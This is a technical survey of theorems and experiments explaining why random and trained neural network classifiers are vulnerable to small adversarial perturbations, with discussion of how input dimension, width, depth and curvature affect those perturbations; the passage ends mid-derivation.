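# Why High-Dimensional Neural Networks Are Sensitive to Adversarial Perturbations: Lower Bounds by Width and Weight Norm

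## Sensitivity to small input changes and why input dimension matters

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into one or more numbers that determine a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that the label comes out wrong. The change can be too small for a person to see. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported and named the effect in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. In every network they studied, they found such an altered copy of every image they tried. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed what became known as the linear explanation, which holds that networks respond to small changes much as linear functions do, so many tiny changes to single pixels add up to a large change in the output. More recently, *Most Convolutional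 Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) studies the problem in networks that scan an image with small filters.

Theorists have since tried to prove that networks must be this sensitive, or at least that most of them are. Their theorems make different assumptions: random weights, training that barely changes the weights, noisy labels and too few parameters to fit them smoothly, a preference for small weights, or data that leave most input directions unused. Nearly all of the theorems depend on the input dimension $d$, the number of coordinates in the input. A colour image has $d = 3{,}072$ at 32 by 32 pixels and $d = 150{,}528$ at 224 by 224.

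### Networks, weights and gradients

A two-layer network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, and $m$ is its width. Neuron number $\ell$ has a weight vector $w_\ell$. It computes the dot product $w_\ell \cdot x$ with the input and applies a fixed function $\psi$, the activation. The output adds up the results with weights $a_\ell$. In the form that Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) use in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*,

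$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} a_\ell\, \psi(w_\ell \cdot x),$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ gives the class. The most common activation is the ReLU, $\psi(t) = \max(0,t)$, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. A deep network repeats the hidden step several times: each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix and applies the activation to every coordinate of the result. Depth is the number of weight matrices, so a two-layer network has depth two.

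Training starts from random weights, usually independent Gaussians with variance one over the number of inputs to the neuron. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations*, explain that with this choice, if the input coordinates have size about 1, the signal reaching each neuron in later layers does too. In the formula above, the entries of $w_\ell$ have variance $1/d$, each $a_\ell$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ keeps the output near size 1 however many neurons there are.

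A weight norm measures the overall size of the weights. One common norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Another, the operator norm of a matrix, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

The input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the vector of derivatives of the output with respect to the input coordinates. It points in the direction in which the output rises fastest at $x$, and its length $\|\nabla f(x)\|$ is the rate of that rise. Double bars mean Euclidean length throughout. The Lipschitz constant $L$ of $f$ over a domain is the smallest number for which $|f(x) - f(z)| \le L\,\|x - z\|$ holds for every pair of inputs in that domain.

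For a ReLU network, the product of the weight matrices' operator norms is an upper bound on $L$, because the ReLU never increases a distance. Szegedy and colleagues computed such bounds for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier. The bounds are between 2.75 and 11 and multiply to about 790,000, but the true value of $L$ may be far lower. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, note that computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known for large networks, and that the product is often too loose to be useful.

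An adversarial perturbation at $x$ is a vector $\delta$, much shorter than $x$, for which $f(x+\delta)$ and $f(x)$ have opposite signs. The relative perturbation is $\|\delta\|/\|x\|$. The robust radius at $x$ is the length of the shortest change to $x$ that alters the class.

### The linear case

Almost everything in the theory of random networks goes back to one calculation, for $f(x) = w \cdot x$ with the entries of $w$ drawn as independent standard Gaussians. Fix an input $x$. The output is a sum of $d$ independent terms, some positive and some negative, which largely cancel, and it follows a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\|x\|$. The gradient is $w$ at every input. Its length is close to $\sqrt{d}$, with very little spread: for $d = 3{,}072$ it is about 55.4, give or take 0.7. The shortest way to bring the output to zero is to walk straight along $w$:

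$$\delta = -\frac{f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\, w, \qquad \|\delta\| = \frac{|f(x)|}{\|w\|} \approx \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Any step slightly longer than this flips the sign. The required length is typically about 1.8% of the input's length at $d = 3{,}072$ and about 0.26% at $d = 150{,}528$. For half of all random draws of $w$, it is less than 0.67 times these values, and for about 95% it is less than twice these values. For a 224 by 224 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a typical change per pixel is smaller than 1/255, the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit file.

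Geometrically, the relative perturbation $|f(x)| / (\|w\|\,\|x\|)$ is the absolute cosine of the angle between $w$ and $x$. In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, with a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. The decision boundary is the plane perpendicular to $w$, so it passes very near $x$ compared with the distance from $x$ to the origin. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) bases its analysis of the nonlinear case on this linear fact, since random networks behave almost linearly near an input.

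A step of length $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ in a uniformly random direction changes the output by only about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, whereas a step of the same length along $w$ changes it by about $\|x\|$. At $d = 3{,}072$, the random step changes the output by about 2% of its typical size. A random step would have to be roughly as long as the input itself to flip the output's sign.

This $\sqrt{d}$ gap also holds for non-Gaussian weights. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves it for all linear classifiers, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended it to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary has small enough curvature. They also showed that an attacker restricted to a random subspace of dimension $s$ needs a step about $\sqrt{d/s}$ times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. If the subspace has 1% of the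 dimensions, the step is only about ten times as long.

Experiments on trained networks show the same contrast. Szegedy and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with $d = 784$. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 per pixel made it misclassify every training image, while Gaussian noise of size 0.1 per pixel caused no errors. For the same reason, training on images with random noise is a poor defence. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a network with their fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. The network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. Training on images with random changes of the same size per pixel left this error rate at 86.2% or higher, while training on adversarial examples reduced it to 17.9%.

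### Dimension alone does not decide

In the original linear explanation, Goodfellow and colleagues observed that if every coordinate may change by a fixed small amount, the change in $w \cdot x$ can grow in proportion to the input dimension $d$. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, replied that $w \cdot x$ itself, which this explanation leaves out, can grow just as fast, in which case the ratio of the change to $w \cdot x$ stays constant.

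They tested this on classifying handwritten 3s and 7s, using images at the usual 28 by 28 pixels and enlarged to 200 by 200. A linear classifier had a 2.7% error rate at both sizes. To make it misclassify 99% of the test digits, they needed perturbations of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Enlarging the images also multiplies their own Euclidean length by about seven, so the perturbation's size relative to the image hardly changed, although the dimension rose more than fiftyfold. Under the $1/\sqrt{d}$ rule, this relative size should have fallen by a factor of seven.

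Both sides are right about their own case, because the cosine differs between the two. With random weights, the terms of $w \cdot x$ cancel and the sum grows only like $\sqrt{d}$, while an adversary can choose a change whose terms do not cancel. When training has aligned the weights with the data, the terms of $w \cdot x$ do not cancel either. Tanay and Griffin constructed an extreme example with two classes of 100 by 100 images. The left half is noise in both classes, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly, so moving an image across its boundary means turning black into white, which anybody would notice.

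High dimension therefore allows a large gap between output and gradient but does not guarantee one. A theorem must show why the weights are not aligned with the data, or why they respond strongly to directions that carry no information about the label.

### Why small weights alone do not protect

It is tempting to think that a network with small weights must be insensitive. Multiply $f$ by a constant $c > 0$. The output, the gradient and the Lipschitz constant all grow or shrink by the factor $c$, the sign of the output stays the same at every input, and so does every robust radius. In a ReLU network of depth $t$, multiplying all the weight matrices by $c$ has exactly this effect, with $c^t$ in place of $c$. That is why the theorems of Daniely and Schacham and of Bartlett and colleagues do not depend on the variance of the random weights. (For other activations the argument covers the output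 weights only, since rescaling the hidden weights can change the shape of the function.)

Béthune and colleagues use the same observation in the other direction. Dividing any network $g$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ by $L$ gives a network with Lipschitz constant 1 and the same decision boundary. They designed a network to satisfy this constraint by construction and trained it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with the labels replaced by random ones. It reached 99.96% accuracy on the random labels. A Lipschitz constant of 1 evidently does not rule out any decision boundary, however intricate, but it does limit the size of the output near that boundary.

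Sensitivity can be measured relative to two scales in the literature, one of which is the size of the output. If $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, flipping the sign at $x$ requires changing the output by at least $|f(x)|$, so the robust radius is at least $|f(x)|/L$. Rescaling $f$ does not change this ratio. Szegedy and colleagues wrote that small layer bounds guarantee the absence of adversarial examples, but this is true only if the outputs are not correspondingly small.

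We can also compare $L$ with the smallest value needed to fit the labels. If a network outputs $+1$ at one training input and $-1$ at another, at distance $r$, then $L \ge 2/r$. This bound holds for any function that fits the two labels, so shrinking the weights until $L$ falls below $2/r$ means no longer fitting them. The law of robustness gives a higher lower bound for models with few parameters that fit noisy labels, on data with isoperimetry (where any Lipschitz function is nearly constant on most inputs).

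### Three claims that go by the name of sensitivity

A linear function has the same gradient everywhere, but a network's gradient varies with the input. Two theorems about a network's gradient can therefore sound alike but be different results, because they concern the gradient at different inputs.

Some theorems show that most inputs have an adversarial perturbation whose length is a small fraction of $\|x\|$. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) proves that, as the dimension and the width grow, a perturbation whose length relative to $\|x\|$ tends to zero flips the sign of the output with high probability. Such theorems usually fix the input and draw the weights at random, but they also imply that most random networks are vulnerable on most inputs. If, for each input, at most 1% of random networks resist small perturbations, then at most 10% of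 networks can resist them on more than 10% of the inputs. Daniely and Schacham draw this conclusion for every input distribution, including those for which some other classifier would be robust. The vulnerability in their theorem therefore comes from the network, whereas other results concern special distributions on which no classifier can be robust.

Other theorems give lower bounds on the average of $\|\nabla f(x)\|$, or of its square, over inputs. These averages also make sense in regression, where there is no predicted class to change. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) studies regression and takes robustness to mean that predictions stay stable when the test data change.

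The weakest claim is that the network has a large Lipschitz constant. This requires only one pair of inputs, anywhere in the domain, whose outputs are much farther apart than the inputs are.

Either of the other two claims implies a large Lipschitz constant $L$. The constant is at least as large as the gradient norm at any input, and so at least as large as the average. If a perturbation $\delta$ flips the sign of $f$ at $x$, then $L \ge |f(x)|/\|\delta\|$, which is large when $\delta$ is small and $|f(x)|$ is not. However, a large Lipschitz constant implies neither of the other claims. A function can be flat nearly everywhere but very steep in a small region that no data reach, in which case its Lipschitz constant is very large but typical inputs are safe from small perturbations.

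Sign flips and large average gradients also do not imply each other. A function that oscillates quickly between 0.9 and 1.1 has a large average gradient but never changes sign. Conversely, a function can be flat at every data point but change sign a short distance away, so its average gradient over the data is zero even though every point has an adversarial example.

A large gradient at $x$ produces a flip if the gradient stays nearly the same over a step of length $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, or a little more. Whether this holds for trained networks is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a test on trained ReLU networks, whose input space divides into regions on which the function is exactly linear. The path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many regions, more than a path in a random direction did, and the paper presents this as a refutation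 of the linear explanation. The result refutes the idea that both images lie in one linear region, but it is less clear that it refutes approximate linearity, because a count of crossings does not measure how much the gradient changes at each one.

In a theorem about label flips, a lower bound on sensitivity takes the form of an upper bound on the perturbation an attacker needs. If the gradient keeps a length of at least $g$ and roughly the same direction along the attacker's path, a step of about $|f(x)|/g$ is enough. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, similarly distinguishes successful attacks, which give upper bounds on the robust radius, from certificates, which prove lower bounds.

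A lower bound on the Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how large the guarantee $|f(x)|/L$ can be, but it does not show whether an adversarial example exists near any particular input.

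## Two-layer networks with random weights

For a random linear function, the output at a fixed input $x$ is small compared with the gradient, so a short step along the gradient changes the output's sign. Bubeck and colleagues proved that one such step also works on most two-layer networks with random weights. This is harder to prove because a network's gradient changes as the input moves, so the slope along the step could flatten out after $x$, before the output reaches zero.

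### Value, gradient and stability

The proof uses three facts about the network and a fixed input $x$. The output $|f(x)|$ is small, the gradient $\|\nabla f(x)\|$ is large by comparison, and the gradient barely changes within the distance the attacker has to move $x$. Later proofs for other random networks follow the same plan. For example, *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* has these three facts as its main lemmas.

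If the activation is smooth, the third fact follows from a bound on the curvature. Suppose that $f(x) = v > 0$, that the gradient at $x$ has length $G$, and that the curvature near $x$ is at most $H$, meaning that the slope in any fixed direction changes by at most $H$ per unit of distance. Now walk a distance $t$ from $x$ in the direction opposite to the gradient. The output starts at $v$ and falls at the rate $G$, and the curvature can give back at most $Ht^2/2$:

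$$f\!\left(x - t\,\frac{\nabla f(x)}{G}\right) \le v - Gt + \frac{H t^2}{2}.$$

At $t = 2v/G$, the right-hand side equals $-v + 2Hv^2/G^2$, which is negative exactly when

$$G^2 > 2Hv.$$

Under this condition, a step of length $2v/G$ flips the sign. (If the output is negative, the attacker steps along the gradient instead, and $|v|$ replaces $v$.) When $v = G = 1$ and $H = 0.1$, for example, the step has length 2 and the output ends at $-0.8$ or lower. With $H = 0.6$, the bound only shows that the output is at most $0.2$, so the argument fails. Changing the step length would not help, because the function $1 - t + 0.3t^2$ has these values of $v$, $G$ and $H$ and is always positive.

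Multiplying $f$ by a constant $c$ multiplies both sides of the condition by $c^2$, so the scale of the output weights doesn't matter here, just as it didn't for the robust radius.

Smoothness helps the attacker in this argument. A small $H$ means that the slope at $x$ persists for the whole step, whereas with a large $H$ the function may bend back before it reaches zero. A small $H$ also limits how much closer another adversarial example could be, because the output cannot fall much faster than $G$ in any direction. If $Hv/G^2 = 0.1$, the shortest perturbation that brings the output to zero is between 0.95 and 1.06 times $v/G$ long.

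A second version of the argument avoids second derivatives, which matters for the ReLU. If the gradient at every point within the attacker's step differs from $\nabla f(x)$ by at most $\varepsilon G$, then a step of length $s$ lowers the output by at least $(1-\varepsilon)Gs$, and a step of length $2v/G$ flips the sign whenever $\varepsilon < 1/2$. As Bartlett and colleagues point out, this version still holds when the gradient jumps suddenly, provided the jumps are small compared with $G$.

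### How the three quantities depend on width and dimension

The network is the random two-layer network from the previous section, with activation $\psi$, Gaussian weight vectors $w_\ell$ of length close to 1, and random output signs $a_\ell$. Bubeck and colleagues take an input $x$ of length $\sqrt{d}$, so each neuron's pre-activation, the value $w_\ell \cdot x$ passed to $\psi$, is a standard Gaussian.

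The output $f(x)$ is $1/\sqrt{m}$ times a sum of $m$ terms of size about 1 with independent random signs. Such a sum grows like $\sqrt{m}$, and the factor $1/\sqrt{m}$ cancels the growth. More precisely, $\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = \mathbb{E}[\psi(X)^2]$ for a standard Gaussian $X$. This value does not depend on $m$ or $d$, and it is $1/2$ for the ReLU.

The gradient is

$$\nabla f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} a_\ell\, \psi'(w_\ell \cdot x)\, w_\ell .$$

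The gradient has the same structure, except that each term is now a vector of length about 1 multiplied by the slope of the activation. To prove that the gradient is long, Bubeck and colleagues split each $w_\ell$ into its component along $x$ and the remainder. The slope $\psi'(w_\ell \cdot x)$ depends only on the component along $x$, and the remainders are independent of that component and Gaussian in $d-1$ dimensions. Multiplied by their slopes, the remainders therefore add up to a Gaussian vector whose length is very close to the root mean square of the slopes. For the ReLU, half of the neurons have slope 1 and the other half slope 0, so the gradient length is about $\sqrt{1/2} \approx 0.71$.

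Curvature behaves differently. In a fixed direction $u$ of length 1, it equals

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}} \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} a_\ell\, (w_\ell \cdot u)^2\, \psi''(w_\ell \cdot x).$$

A random weight vector has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ along $u$. The square of that component is about $1/d$, and the whole sum is about the same size. But $H$ must also cover the worst direction. A grid fine enough to represent all directions in $d$ dimensions has a number of points exponential in $d$, and the largest of that many Gaussian values is about $\sqrt{d}$ times a typical one, which raises the sum from $1/d$ to $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a narrow network, neuron $\ell$ alone can contribute more than this, with a curvature of up to about $1/\sqrt{m}$ along its own weight vector.

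| Quantity | One neuron's term, before division by √m | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Output at x | 1 | 1 |
| Length of the gradient at x | 1 | 1 |
| Curvature in a fixed direction | 1/d | 1/d |
| Curvature in the worst direction | up to 1 | 1/√d + 1/√m |

The table omits constants and logarithmic factors. With these sizes, $G^2$ stays constant while $2Hv$ shrinks as $d$ and $m$ grow, so the condition $G^2 > 2Hv$ eventually holds. The step $2v/G$ has length of order 1, which is $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the input's length.

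The output and the gradient are sums over the same $m$ neurons with the same random signs, so both grow like $\sqrt{m}$ and the width cancels from the step. The prefactor also cancels because it scales both equally. Adding neurons therefore does not make a random network more robust. Width matters only through the curvature, which could make the linear approximation inaccurate when there are too few neurons.

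For the ReLU, the comparison with the linear case is exact at the point $x$. The vector $a_\ell w_\ell$ is Gaussian. Given this vector, the sign $a_\ell$ is still equally likely to be positive or negative, and it determines whether neuron $\ell$ is active at $x$. The gradient is therefore a sum of independent Gaussian vectors over a random half of the neurons, and its direction is uniformly random. Since $f(x) = \nabla f(x) \cdot x$ for a ReLU network without constant terms, the ratio $|f(x)| / (\|\nabla f(x)\|\,\|x\|)$ is the absolute cosine between $x$ and a random direction, just as for a random linear function. Bartlett and colleagues prove the corresponding fact for any depth. The only difficult part of proving the ReLU theorem is showing that the gradient stays nearly the same as the input moves away from $x$.

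### The theorem for smooth activations

The first theorem in Bubeck and colleagues covers any activation that is not constant, has a bounded slope, and has a slope that itself changes at a bounded rate. Choose a failure probability $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. There are constants $C_1, \dots, C_4$, depending only on the activation, such that if

$$m \ge C_1 \log^3(1/\gamma) \quad\text{and}\quad d \ge C_2 \log(m/\gamma)\,\log(1/\gamma),$$

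then with probability at least $1-\gamma$ over the random weights, $f(x + \eta\nabla f(x))$ and $f(x)$ have opposite signs, where $\eta$ has the opposite sign to $f(x)$ and size $C_3\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}\,/\,\|\nabla f(x)\|^2$. The perturbation $\eta\nabla f(x)$ is no longer than $C_4\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}$.

The smallest permitted width depends on $\gamma$ but not on $d$. The second condition sets a ceiling on the width, which we can rewrite as

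$$m \le \gamma \exp\!\left(\frac{d}{C_2\log(1/\gamma)}\right).$$

For a fixed failure probability $\gamma$, this upper limit is exponential in the dimension $d$. If $\gamma$ has to shrink like a power of $1/d$, the limit is slightly lower, and Bubeck and colleagues call it subexponential.

A smaller $\gamma$ requires a longer step because the output is roughly Gaussian and occasionally large. Reducing the failure probability from 1% to 0.01% lengthens the step by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$. The theorem fixes the attacker's step in advance so that it is long enough for nearly all random draws. An attacker who knows $f(x)$ can usually take a shorter step.

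The ceiling on the width comes from the method of proof. The attacker's direction depends on the weights, so it is not enough to show that the gradient is stable for one displacement $\delta$ fixed beforehand. Bubeck and colleagues need stability for every $\delta$ up to some length $R$ at once, and they obtain it with a covering argument. They place a finite grid over all displacements in that range and all directions in which the gradient could change. For a single grid point, Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random terms, makes a large change extremely unlikely. The grid has at most $(10R/\varepsilon)^{2d}$ points, where $\varepsilon$ is its spacing, and the probability of failure at each one is small enough that, even added up over the whole grid, the total stays below $\gamma$. A separate estimate limits what can happen between grid points. The resulting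 bound on the change of the gradient is

$$20 R\beta\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(Rm/\gamma)}{d}} + \frac{\log(1/\gamma)}{\sqrt{m}}\right),$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which the activation's slope can change. The two terms match the $1/\sqrt{d}$ and $1/\sqrt{m}$ in the table. The $\log m$ comes from the grid, whose spacing has to shrink as $m$ grows because the estimate between grid points gets worse with width. Bubeck and colleagues suspected that a better estimate might remove the ceiling, and *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* later did away with it by a different method.

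The input's length matters for activations other than the ReLU. Montanari and Wu give the example of a shifted ReLU, $\psi(t) = \max(0, t-1)$. If $x$ is much shorter than $\sqrt{d}$, all pre-activations are likely to lie well below 1, so every neuron outputs zero and small perturbations don't change the output. Bubeck and colleagues therefore require inputs of length proportional to $\sqrt{d}$ for smooth activations, whereas their ReLU theorem holds for any nonzero input because rescaling the input only rescales the output. They also allow a constant term inside each neuron, which acts like an extra input coordinate with a fixed value that the attacker leaves unchanged.

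The theorem gives informative rates, but its constants are too large to be of much use at realistic image sizes. The published proof bounds the step by $64\sqrt{\log(1/\gamma)}/c^3$, where $c$ is the root mean square of the activation's slope and is at most 1 after rescaling. For a 1% failure probability ($\gamma = 0.01$), this bound is at least 137. When scaled as the theorem requires, a 224 by 224 colour image has length 388 and a 32 by 32 one has length 55, so the bound exceeds the length of the smaller image.

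### ReLU neurons that switch along the step

The curvature condition does not apply to the ReLU. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero wherever it exists, but its gradient jumps whenever a pre-activation changes sign. Each jump has a length of about $1/\sqrt{m}$.

These jumps do little harm when the displacement $\delta$ does not depend on the weights. A neuron switches between $x$ and $x+\delta$ with probability equal to the angle between these two vectors divided by $\pi$. For a step of length 1 perpendicular to $x$ at $d = 3{,}072$, that is about 0.57%, so roughly 57 neurons switch in a network of 10,000. Their jumps have random signs and partly cancel. The total change in the gradient is about the square root of the switching probability, or 0.076, which is 11% of the gradient's length of 0.71. The width cancels again because a wider network has more switches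 but smaller jumps. In general, the change shrinks like $d^{-1/4}$, which is slower than the $d^{-1/2}$ for smooth activations but still goes to zero.

The attacker's actual step does depend on the weights, so the proof again needs a grid. The gradient is now harder to control between grid points, because two inputs can be arbitrarily close and still lie on opposite sides of a neuron's switch. Bubeck and colleagues handle this by counting the neurons that can switch near each grid point. If the spacing is of order $m^{-4}$, where $m$ is the width, any given neuron is very unlikely to switch within that distance of a given grid point. The grid is so large that some points will have several such neurons nearby, but with high probability none has more than $4d$. Together, that many neurons can change the gradient by at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is small when $m$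 is well above $d$, and the first version of the paper, from April 2021, proved the ReLU theorem only for $m \ge C\,d\log^2 d$.

The published version adds a second argument for narrower networks, which needs no grid and refines one that Daniely and Schacham had used for widths far below $d$. At $x$, only a small share of the neurons have a pre-activation close to zero. Any other neuron switches only if the displacement $\delta$ changes its pre-activation by a sizeable amount. Few neurons can change this much at once, because the squared changes sum to at most $\|W\|^2\|\delta\|^2$, where $W$ is the matrix of hidden weights and $\|W\|$ is its operator norm. This limits the number of switches for all $\delta$ within the allowed distance simultaneously. The proof then shows that no set of so few neurons contributes much to the gradient.

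With both arguments combined, the ReLU theorem has the same conclusion as the smooth one, under the conditions

$$m \ge C_1\log^6(d)\log(1/\gamma), \quad d \ge C_2\log^3(d)\log(1/\gamma), \quad \frac{d}{\log d} \ge C_3\log^4(m)\log(1/\gamma).$$

The last condition again limits the width to roughly $\exp(d^{0.24})$. Bubeck and colleagues remark that a modified proof would allow any exponent below $1/2$. Unlike in the smooth case, the smallest permitted width grows with $d$, but only as a power of $\log d$.

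These conditions are even further from practical sizes than those of the smooth theorem. In the narrow range, the proof bounds the change in the gradient by $60/\log d$, which falls below the gradient's length of 0.71 only when $d$ exceeds about $10^{37}$. The 11% estimate above suggests that the true change is far smaller, but it applies to a displacement chosen independently of the weights, so it does not replace the proof.

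### One direction for all inputs

For the ReLU, the attacker does not even need the gradient at $x$. Bubeck and colleagues observe that their proof also works for a step along

$$u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} a_\ell w_\ell,$$

a direction that depends on the network but not on the input. The gradient at any given input is the same sum restricted to the active neurons, about half of them, so it has a large component along $u$. The slope along $u$ is about 0.5, compared with 0.71 along the gradient itself, and a step along $u$ has to be about 1.4 times as long. The attacker still has to know the sign of $f(x)$ to choose between $u$ and $-u$. Bubeck and colleagues connect this with universal perturbations, which are single perturbations that fool trained image classifiers on many different inputs.

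A later paper, *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks*, shows that a linear classifier can classify one-step perturbations by label without using the inputs. In random two-layer ReLU networks, perturbations that lower the output have a negative dot product with the direction $u$, and those that raise it have a positive one, so the plane perpendicular to $u$ separates the two groups.

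### Experiments

Bubeck and colleagues tested the prediction on random ReLU networks with random inputs of length $\sqrt{d}$. For each input, they searched for the smallest $\eta$, up to $|\eta| = 20$, for which the single step $\eta\nabla f(x)$ changed the sign of the output. They drew 100 networks for each combination of width and dimension and tried 100 inputs on each. The dimensions ranged from 10 to 500, and the networks with one hidden layer had up to a million neurons.

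When $d$ and $m$ were both larger than 50, the step always flipped the sign. The average smallest $\eta$ and the average gradient length were about the same for all dimensions and widths, although the average of $\eta$ excludes failed searches. The perturbation's length therefore stayed roughly constant while the input's length grew like $\sqrt{d}$, as the theory predicts. If the network were exactly linear along the step, the smallest $|\eta|$ would average about 1.1 and almost never reach 20, so most failures in the smallest networks probably occurred because the gradient changed along the step.

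The same pattern appeared in networks with two to six hidden layers, but $d$ and $m$ had to be larger in deeper networks before every case flipped. Replacing the $\pm 1$ output weights with Gaussian ones made no qualitative difference.

These results matter because the proofs don't cover networks this small. The constants in the theorems require a dimension far larger than 50, yet at 50 the linear approximation is already accurate enough to flip the output for every tested input. The experiments included no trained networks or real images, so they test the theorem only in the setting it covers.

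### Limits of the result

The input has to be fixed before the weights are drawn, because an input chosen afterwards can be robust. One example, for a ReLU network with $m \le d$, is the input $x$ of length $\sqrt{d}$ that points along $u$. This input is slightly aligned with $w_\ell$ when $a_\ell = +1$ and with $-w_\ell$ when $a_\ell = -1$, so the terms of the output no longer cancel, and $f(x)$ is about $\sqrt{d}/2$ instead of about 1. The network's Lipschitz constant is at most about 2, so any perturbation that flips the sign must have length at least about $\sqrt{d}/4$, a quarter of the input's length. Such inputs are rare among random ones, but training fits the weights to the data, and the theorem does not cover weights that depend on the input. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to trained networks whose weights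 have stayed close to their random starting values.

Bubeck and colleagues point out that adversarial training can produce networks that are fairly robust to one gradient step but still fail when the attacker takes several, recomputing the gradient each time. For such networks, the gradient at $x$ is evidently a poor guide to the function a short distance away, so we cannot assume that the stability part of the argument holds, even though adversarial examples exist.

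The theorem concerns the sign of the output and does not involve a correct label. An untrained network's output at $x$ is positive or negative with equal probability, so its sign is wrong half of the time, and in those cases the attacker's step corrects it.

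## Depth, narrow layers and convolution in random networks

In 2020, before the two-layer theorem appeared, Daniely and Schacham proved that most random ReLU networks of any fixed depth have adversarial perturbations of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$, provided that each layer is much narrower than the one before. They conjectured that the width condition is unnecessary and that a similar theorem holds for convolutional networks. Later papers have largely confirmed both conjectures, though their conditions and perturbation sizes differ.

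### Layers that shrink

The theorem requires $m_1/d$, $m_2/m_1$ and all later ratios to go to zero as the input dimension $d$ grows, where $m_1, m_2, \dots$ are the widths of the hidden layers in order. For any fixed nonzero input $x$, the attack then succeeds with probability tending to one. The attack is gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its path has length at most $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ times a logarithmic factor.

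A single-step attack requires the gradient to keep its direction, but an attack that follows the gradient flow only requires the gradient's norm to stay large.

Daniely and Schacham show that the gradient stays long by writing it as a product of the weight matrices, with the columns belonging to inactive neurons set to zero. They call a matrix $c$-surjective if the image of the unit ball under it contains the ball of radius $c$. A product of $t$ such matrices is $c^t$-surjective. The gradient is a matrix with a single row, so it is $c^t$-surjective exactly when its length is at least $c^t$.

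The width condition ensures that the matrices remain surjective when neurons switch off. Take a random matrix with $k$ rows and $m$ columns, whose entries have variance $1/m$, and delete a random half of the columns. The remaining matrix is $c$-surjective for $c$ up to about $\sqrt{1/2} - \sqrt{k/m}$, which is 0.39 when $k = m/10$ and zero when $k = m/2$. If the two layers are equally wide, the remaining $m/2$ columns cannot produce all vectors with $m$ coordinates, so the argument fails. Since the set of inactive neurons depends on the weights, the proof has to cover every deletion that leaves a fixed fraction of the columns, which requires $k/m$ to be even smaller.

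The proof also limits how many neurons switch off along the path. If $\|x\| = \sqrt{d}$, the path is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log d}$ long, and the signal in each layer moves by no more than a constant times that. By the sum-of-squares count that Bubeck and colleagues later refined for narrow two-layer networks, no more than order $\log d$ of the neurons that were clearly active at $x$ can switch off in any layer. The narrowest layer therefore has to be much wider than $\log d$. (The theorem as stated only asks for the last hidden layer to grow without bound, but its proof uses this stronger condition.)

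Daniely and Schacham also ran a small experiment on trained networks with one to seven hidden layers of 100 neurons each, which classified MNIST digits as even or odd. They rescaled the images to length 28, which makes the predicted scale $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ equal to 1, and found adversarial examples at a distance of "a few units" for most of 1,000 images. The theorem does not cover trained weights or hidden layers of equal width, so the experiment does not test it, but the results suggest that both restrictions are stronger than necessary.

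### The narrowest layer so far

Bartlett and colleagues allowed the widths to rise and fall from layer to layer. Let $m_{\min}$ and $m_{\max}$ be the smallest and largest of the hidden widths and the input dimension. For a ReLU network of fixed depth and a failure probability $\delta$, their condition is

$$m_{\min} \ge c_1 (\log m_{\max})^{c_2} \log(1/\delta),$$

where the constants depend on the depth. Any network whose widths are fixed powers of $d$ satisfies this once $d$ is large enough. One step along the gradient, with a relative length of at most $c_3\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/d}$, then flips the sign with probability at least $1-\delta$. The new output is also at least as large in absolute value as the old one, so the attacker does not merely push the input just past the boundary.

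At the input $x$ itself, the random signs of the weights make each neuron equally likely to be active or inactive, as with two layers. The gradient therefore has the same distribution as a product of Gaussian matrices with a random half of the neurons removed, and the length of this product is easy to estimate.

The harder part is again to show that the gradient barely changes between $x$ and a nearby point $y$. Bartlett and colleagues split the change into one term per hidden layer:

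$$\nabla f(x) - \nabla f(y) = \sum_j A_j(x)\,\bigl[D_j(x) - D_j(y)\bigr]\,B_j(y).$$

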